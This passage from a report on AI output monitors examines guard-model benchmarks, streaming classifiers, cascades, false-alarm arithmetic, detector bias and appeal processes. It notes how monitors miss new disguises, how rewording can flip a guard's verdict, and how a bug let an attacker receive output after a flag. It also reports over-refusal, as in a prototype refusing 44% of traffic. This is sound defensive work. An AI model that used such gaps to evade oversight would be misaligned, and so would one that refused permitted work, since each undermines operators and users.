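The theorem shows that such a model and such a standard of harm exist, not that any company's model behaves this way. An ordinary reader couldn't solve the puzzle either, so the proof doesn't describe hidden instructions that a user could read and follow. It better fits outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. Ball and colleagues concede that some of their constructions are contrived but warn against dismissing them. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

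Virus scanners have long faced the limit set by Rice's theorem, but they are still worth running because they stop a great deal of malware. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend treating harmful outputs as a security problem, with monitors as one defence among several. An operator can also restrict which users and connected tools can access sensitive capabilities, so that safety depends less on recognising every harmful response.

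## Can these methods run on a live service without too many false alarms?

A plagiarism check can take minutes because nobody is waiting for it, but a chatbot user notices a delay of a second. A chatbot monitor also usually acts without human review, and nearly everything it checks is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate affects many people.

### Speed and price

Waibl and colleagues measured detection, delay and cost for the 33 systems in their benchmark, though they didn't run every system on every test. On model responses, the top group consisted of the leading system and four others that didn't catch significantly less.

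| System | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Seconds per check | Cost per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $14 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $107 |
| PolyGuard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $243 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are guard models, and the other three are general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Qwen3Guard matched GPT-5.2 on detection and was almost nine times as fast. The costs are for checking one response at a time. Checking many at once cut Qwen3Guard's cost to $11 and PolyGuard's to $3.

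The timings favour the guard models somewhat, because Waibl and colleagues ran them on their own hardware and excluded network time, while they reached the commercial models over the internet from a single machine in the United States. When they compared only systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

The detection figures come from an easy test set of 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses. A model wrote all of them, and the researchers deliberately left out borderline cases. Real traffic has many borderline cases, so a monitor will probably make more mistakes there.

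The user also waits longer than the 0.13 seconds the check takes, because this version of Qwen3Guard reads finished responses. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the user would see nothing until the check was over. GPT-5.2 is too slow to avoid this delay by checking the answer every few words.

Faster hardware may help. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate that a chip built around a single model design could return a guard's verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. They haven't manufactured the chip yet, so their estimate comes from circuit simulations.

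### Judging unfinished text

A streaming monitor avoids the ten-second wait, but it has to judge a response before knowing how it ends. Anthropic's first output classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was trained to estimate after every token whether the complete response would be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as the estimate passes a threshold, and later text can't reverse that decision. To account for this, the training gradually switched from scoring the classifier on its current estimate to scoring it on its highest estimate so far. A brief false alarm then counted against the classifier for the rest of a harmless response.

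Forecasting has a flaw. Suppose two responses share the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. A classifier trained equally on both learns to rate the opening as 50% likely to be harmful, although nothing in it is. For the probe in Anthropic's later system, Cunningham and colleagues gave each token's error a different weight:

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / (exp(z₁ / τ) + exp(z₂ / τ) + … + exp(zₙ / τ))

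Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the preceding tokens, and a negative score means "harmless". The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With three scores of −3, −3 and 2, the first two tokens get less than 1% of the weight each and the third gets about 99%. The probe is therefore penalised very little for rating the opening of a harmful response as harmless, while in a harmless response nearly all the penalty comes from tokens it confidently scores as harmful.

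The service also has to act promptly when the classifier flags a response. During the 2025 tests, the classifier flagged the responses to one hired attacker, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As a result, the attacker seemed to have found a method that worked on every question.

### What a cascade misses

In a cascade, a cheap first stage decides what a better second stage will examine. As with source retrieval and text alignment, the second stage never sees what the first one misses, so the overall recall is a product:

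recall of the cascade = share of violations the first stage passes on × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage sends 98% of violations to the second, and the second flags 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%. If a new disguise lowers the 98% to 60%, the cascade catches 58%, and even a perfect second stage would only raise that to 60%.

The first stage should therefore pass on far more exchanges than it needs to, because wrongly passing one on uses some computation but doesn't block anyone. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the second stage examined about 10% of traffic. The first-stage model used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second, so the cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times the computation of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that.

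Replacing the first-stage model with a probe removed most of this computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, but this matters less when a second stage can clear them. In the final system, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

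The probe scores a response continuously, so it may still flag a passage that it missed early on. But for the first cascade, the researchers had set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks they already knew about, so it may miss a new disguise. An operator can look for such misses by sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second stage. The sample has to be large, because if one exchange in a thousand breaks the policy, 100,000 exchanges contain only about 100 violations, and the first stage will already have caught most of them.

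### Anthropic's costs and refusal rates

The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic because its developers had put security first.

Part of the improvement came from narrowing the policy. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the 0.38 points are for chemical weapons alone. With the broader policy, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.7%. That is still a very large reduction, which the developers achieved mainly by describing permitted content in more detail, resetting the thresholds and varying the training examples more.

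Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. The table shows how much computation each one adds relative to the first, which has separate classifiers for requests and responses.

| System | Added computation (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attacks | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and response | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
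| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less compute than the others. If the first system added about 23.7% to compute, as the published 2025 version did, the final one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The security figure in the bottom row is based on a single successful attack.

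Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and their final system refuses about a third less, at 0.05%. They contrast that 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the two systems before it.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Whether a refusal rate of 0.05% is good depends on how rare violations are. Suppose a service produces a million outputs and 1,000 of them break the policy. A monitor with 95% recall catches 950 of these. The number of compliant outputs it flags depends on its false positive rate.

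| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | about 66% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flags are wrong. The general formula is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (here 0.001), r the recall and f the false positive rate. The base rate matters as much as the monitor. If one essay in ten were plagiarised, a detector with the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 91%. If only ten outputs in a million were violations, as may be the case for something as rare as a request for weapons instructions, then even a false positive rate of 0.05% would give a precision of about 2%.

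The second row of the table also assumes that recall stays at 95%, but recall will fall if the operator cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% just by raising the threshold.

Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate includes both correct and incorrect flags. Because almost all traffic is innocent, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate also limits recall: if a million outputs contained 1,000 violations, a system that flagged 500 outputs could catch at most half of the violations. Only someone who read the flagged exchanges could say how many flags were correct.

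Benchmarks are usually too small to show that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough for a live service. Qwen3Guard flagged none of Waibl and colleagues' 300 harmless responses, but a monitor with a true false positive rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, an operator would need about 6,000 harmless responses with no flags. A sample of 300 is enough to show that Ministral would raise too many false alarms, since its 6.9% rate would produce about 69,000 false flags for 961 true ones on the service in the example.

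Such a test also needs to include unusual harmless responses. Waibl and colleagues separately tested detectors on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The typical specialised detector flagged 50% of them, and the typical general-purpose model flagged 14%. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95% of the real attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless imitations. Newer and larger general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors without catching more attacks.

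### Independent tests of plagiarism tools

Universities have used imperfect detectors for much longer than AI companies have. In *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) tested 15 web-based tools in eight languages. They prepared documents with known plagiarism and scored each tool from 0 (at most one sentence found) to 5 (all or almost all found). The table shows the average scores of three of the tools.

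| How the text was disguised | Urkund | Turnitin | Akademia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Synonyms | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Translated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The tools scored low on undisguised copying mostly because they lacked the sources. On text copied from Wikipedia, which any tool can obtain, Urkund scored 5.0 and Turnitin 4.9. On Wikipedia text paraphrased by hand, they scored 2.7 and 2.0, so disguise lowered their scores even when the source was available. Akademia was the only tool that compared meanings and let users choose a language to translate from. It had the best score on translations despite a small database. The other tools found almost nothing in translated documents except the reference lists.

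Foltýnek and colleagues called a tool "useful" only if it averaged at least 3.75. None did, though five were "partially useful". The tests date from 2018 and 2019, and several vendors replied that they had since fixed some of the problems. Turnitin has also bought three of its competitors in the test, including Urkund.

The researchers paid as much attention to the reports as to the scores, because a disciplinary committee may see only the reports. False positives spoiled the reports of four tools. Only Urkund's downloadable report showed the suspicious passage next to its source.

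They also urged vendors to drop the single percentage that most tools display, because universities were using it to decide cases. A similarity score shows where to look but can't settle whether someone plagiarized, and a low score may mean only that the source isn't in the database. A monitor's score can't settle whether a response is harmful either, because it only estimates how closely the response resembles the "unsafe" examples in the monitor's training data.

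### Tests of AI-text detectors

Since 2023 many universities have also used detectors of machine-written text. These are closer to output monitors than plagiarism tools are, because they judge a text without a source to compare it with. An early independent test, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), concluded that the detectors were unsuitable as evidence of misconduct. They too often flagged human writing or missed machine writing, and they had no equivalent of the matching passages in a plagiarism report. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can verify a detector's claim when the only support for it is the detector's own result, which leaves an accused student with no evidence to rebut.

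The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the commercial detector Pangram had error rates close to zero, while an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. The study, by economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, recommends that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate and then compare detectors at that level. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, adds that all three commercial detectors in the study were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

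Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three products. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that two of them flagged none of 495 human-written passages, while the third, Originality.ai, flagged 19. All three caught at least 99% of text written from simple prompts but did much worse when the model imitated a particular author. The best products now raise few false alarms, at least on passages by bloggers, novelists and scientists, but disguised text can still evade them.

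### Who gets flagged

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. An operator who combines several monitors must choose between acting when any of them flags a text, which causes more false alarms, and acting only when all of them do, which lets more harmful text through.

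The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and language learners tend to use common words. But the two sets of essays also differed in topic and in their writers' ages, so the comparison can't show that language skill alone explains the difference.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, removed that problem by comparing each text with a revised version of itself. They ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers and on the versions corrected by human editors at an editing company. The table shows how often some of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced most of them.

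| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag the text and MAGE less likely, although the author and the content hadn't changed. (The size of MAGE's drop differs between two of the paper's tables, but both show a fall.) The study shows that detectors react to style, but it has no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show that they treat non-native writers worse than others. The extreme rates may also come from the detectors' default thresholds, which nobody had adjusted for academic prose. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, yet it wrongly flagged 26% of the human texts at PAN in 2025, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of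 text can't be carried over to another.

The bias can also change direction with the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech are less predictable on average than those by native writers, the opposite of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text might therefore favour non-native writers in Czech.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked into complaints that detectors single out autistic people. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small. The researchers could only guess from the forum who was autistic,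 and the detector is long out of date. The study is therefore a reason to test current products, but it provides little evidence about how they behave.

Output monitors evaluate a model's writing, so a user's style affects them less directly. Style can still matter when the monitor also processes the request, or when the user asks the model to edit a draft. Differences in language and profession matter more. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged harmless responses almost three times as often in Hindi as in English, and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused chemistry questions far more often than ordinary ones. Operators would miss both differences if they looked only at overall rates.

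### Review and appeal when the monitor acts first

The operator of a live monitor can't wait for a person to review each flag, as a university can, but doesn't have to block everything the monitor detects. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on monitoring at the technology company Cisco, label each conversation twice, once for whether someone is trying to cause harm and once for whether harmful material appears. The operator of a public chatbot might block only the harmful material, while a company might also log the attempts so that its security staff can look into people who keep trying. A wrong log entry does far less immediate damage than a wrongly blocked answer. Berlin and Swanda also warn that customers switch off a monitor that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

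For less dangerous subjects, the operator can have a second model check flagged outputs before blocking them. On the service in the earlier example, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,940 outputs in a million. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, sending only those to GPT-5.2 would cost about $10, and only the users whose outputs were flagged would wait the extra second. The second check helps only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes, and Karne found that monitors tend to miss the same requests.

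Human review of every flag takes much more time. At five minutes each, 10,940 flags would take about 910 hours, while the 1,450 flags at a false positive rate of 0.05% would take about 120. Most operators will have to review only a sample of flags and the cases that users dispute.

Reviewers also disagree. Berlin and Swanda asked three people to label 392 conversations from a public safety test using the same detailed policy, which can run to more than 300 lines. At least one person disagreed with the others on 2% of conversations for hate speech and 30% for non-violent crime. Three language models given the same policy failed to agree on 8%. Some people had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category without checking it against the policy, and others had reacted to alarming words. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, but the results suggest adding a second reviewer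 for vague categories and treating frequent disagreement as a sign that the policy needs rewriting.

So that a reviewer can check a flag, the monitor should save the request, the response up to the point where it stopped, and the rule that triggered the flag. If it uses a library of past cases, it should also save the ones that matched. A score alone gives the reviewer no evidence to check, which is the same problem universities have with AI-text detectors.

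Users need a way to appeal a refusal. A service could put a review button next to it and release the answer if a reviewer finds that the monitor was wrong. A chemist who was wrongly refused might then get the answer an hour late instead of not at all. But attackers can appeal too, and a precise explanation would tell them which words to change, which is often enough to change a guard model's decision. A reasonable compromise is to tell the user which policy the monitor applied and show the full evidence only to the reviewer. Reviewers will also be reading private conversations, which users can agree to when they appeal but not when their conversations are selected for a random audit.

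A person should review the flags before the service penalizes an account. Even at a precision of 66%, about one flag in three is wrong, and repeated flags aren't independent evidence when they all come from the same innocent job. Penalizing an account on flags alone would be the same kind of mistake universities made when they treated a similarity percentage as proof, though they had time to correct it before imposing a penalty.

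Operators can find some errors before they harm anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode for a month, scoring live traffic without blocking anything. During such a trial, an operator can read a sample of the flags and compare false positive rates across languages and subjects. Each language and subject needs its own large sample, for the same reason that 300 harmless responses were too few.

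Once the monitor is live, the operator can use successful appeals to find where it is too strict, and add those cases to its training data as harmless examples. But these cases are a skewed sample, because people who write the service's main language poorly, or don't know they can object, will appeal less often. Appeals also reveal only false alarms, since users who asked for a harmful answer and received it have no reason to complain. The operator therefore still has to check a random sample of the responses the monitor let through.
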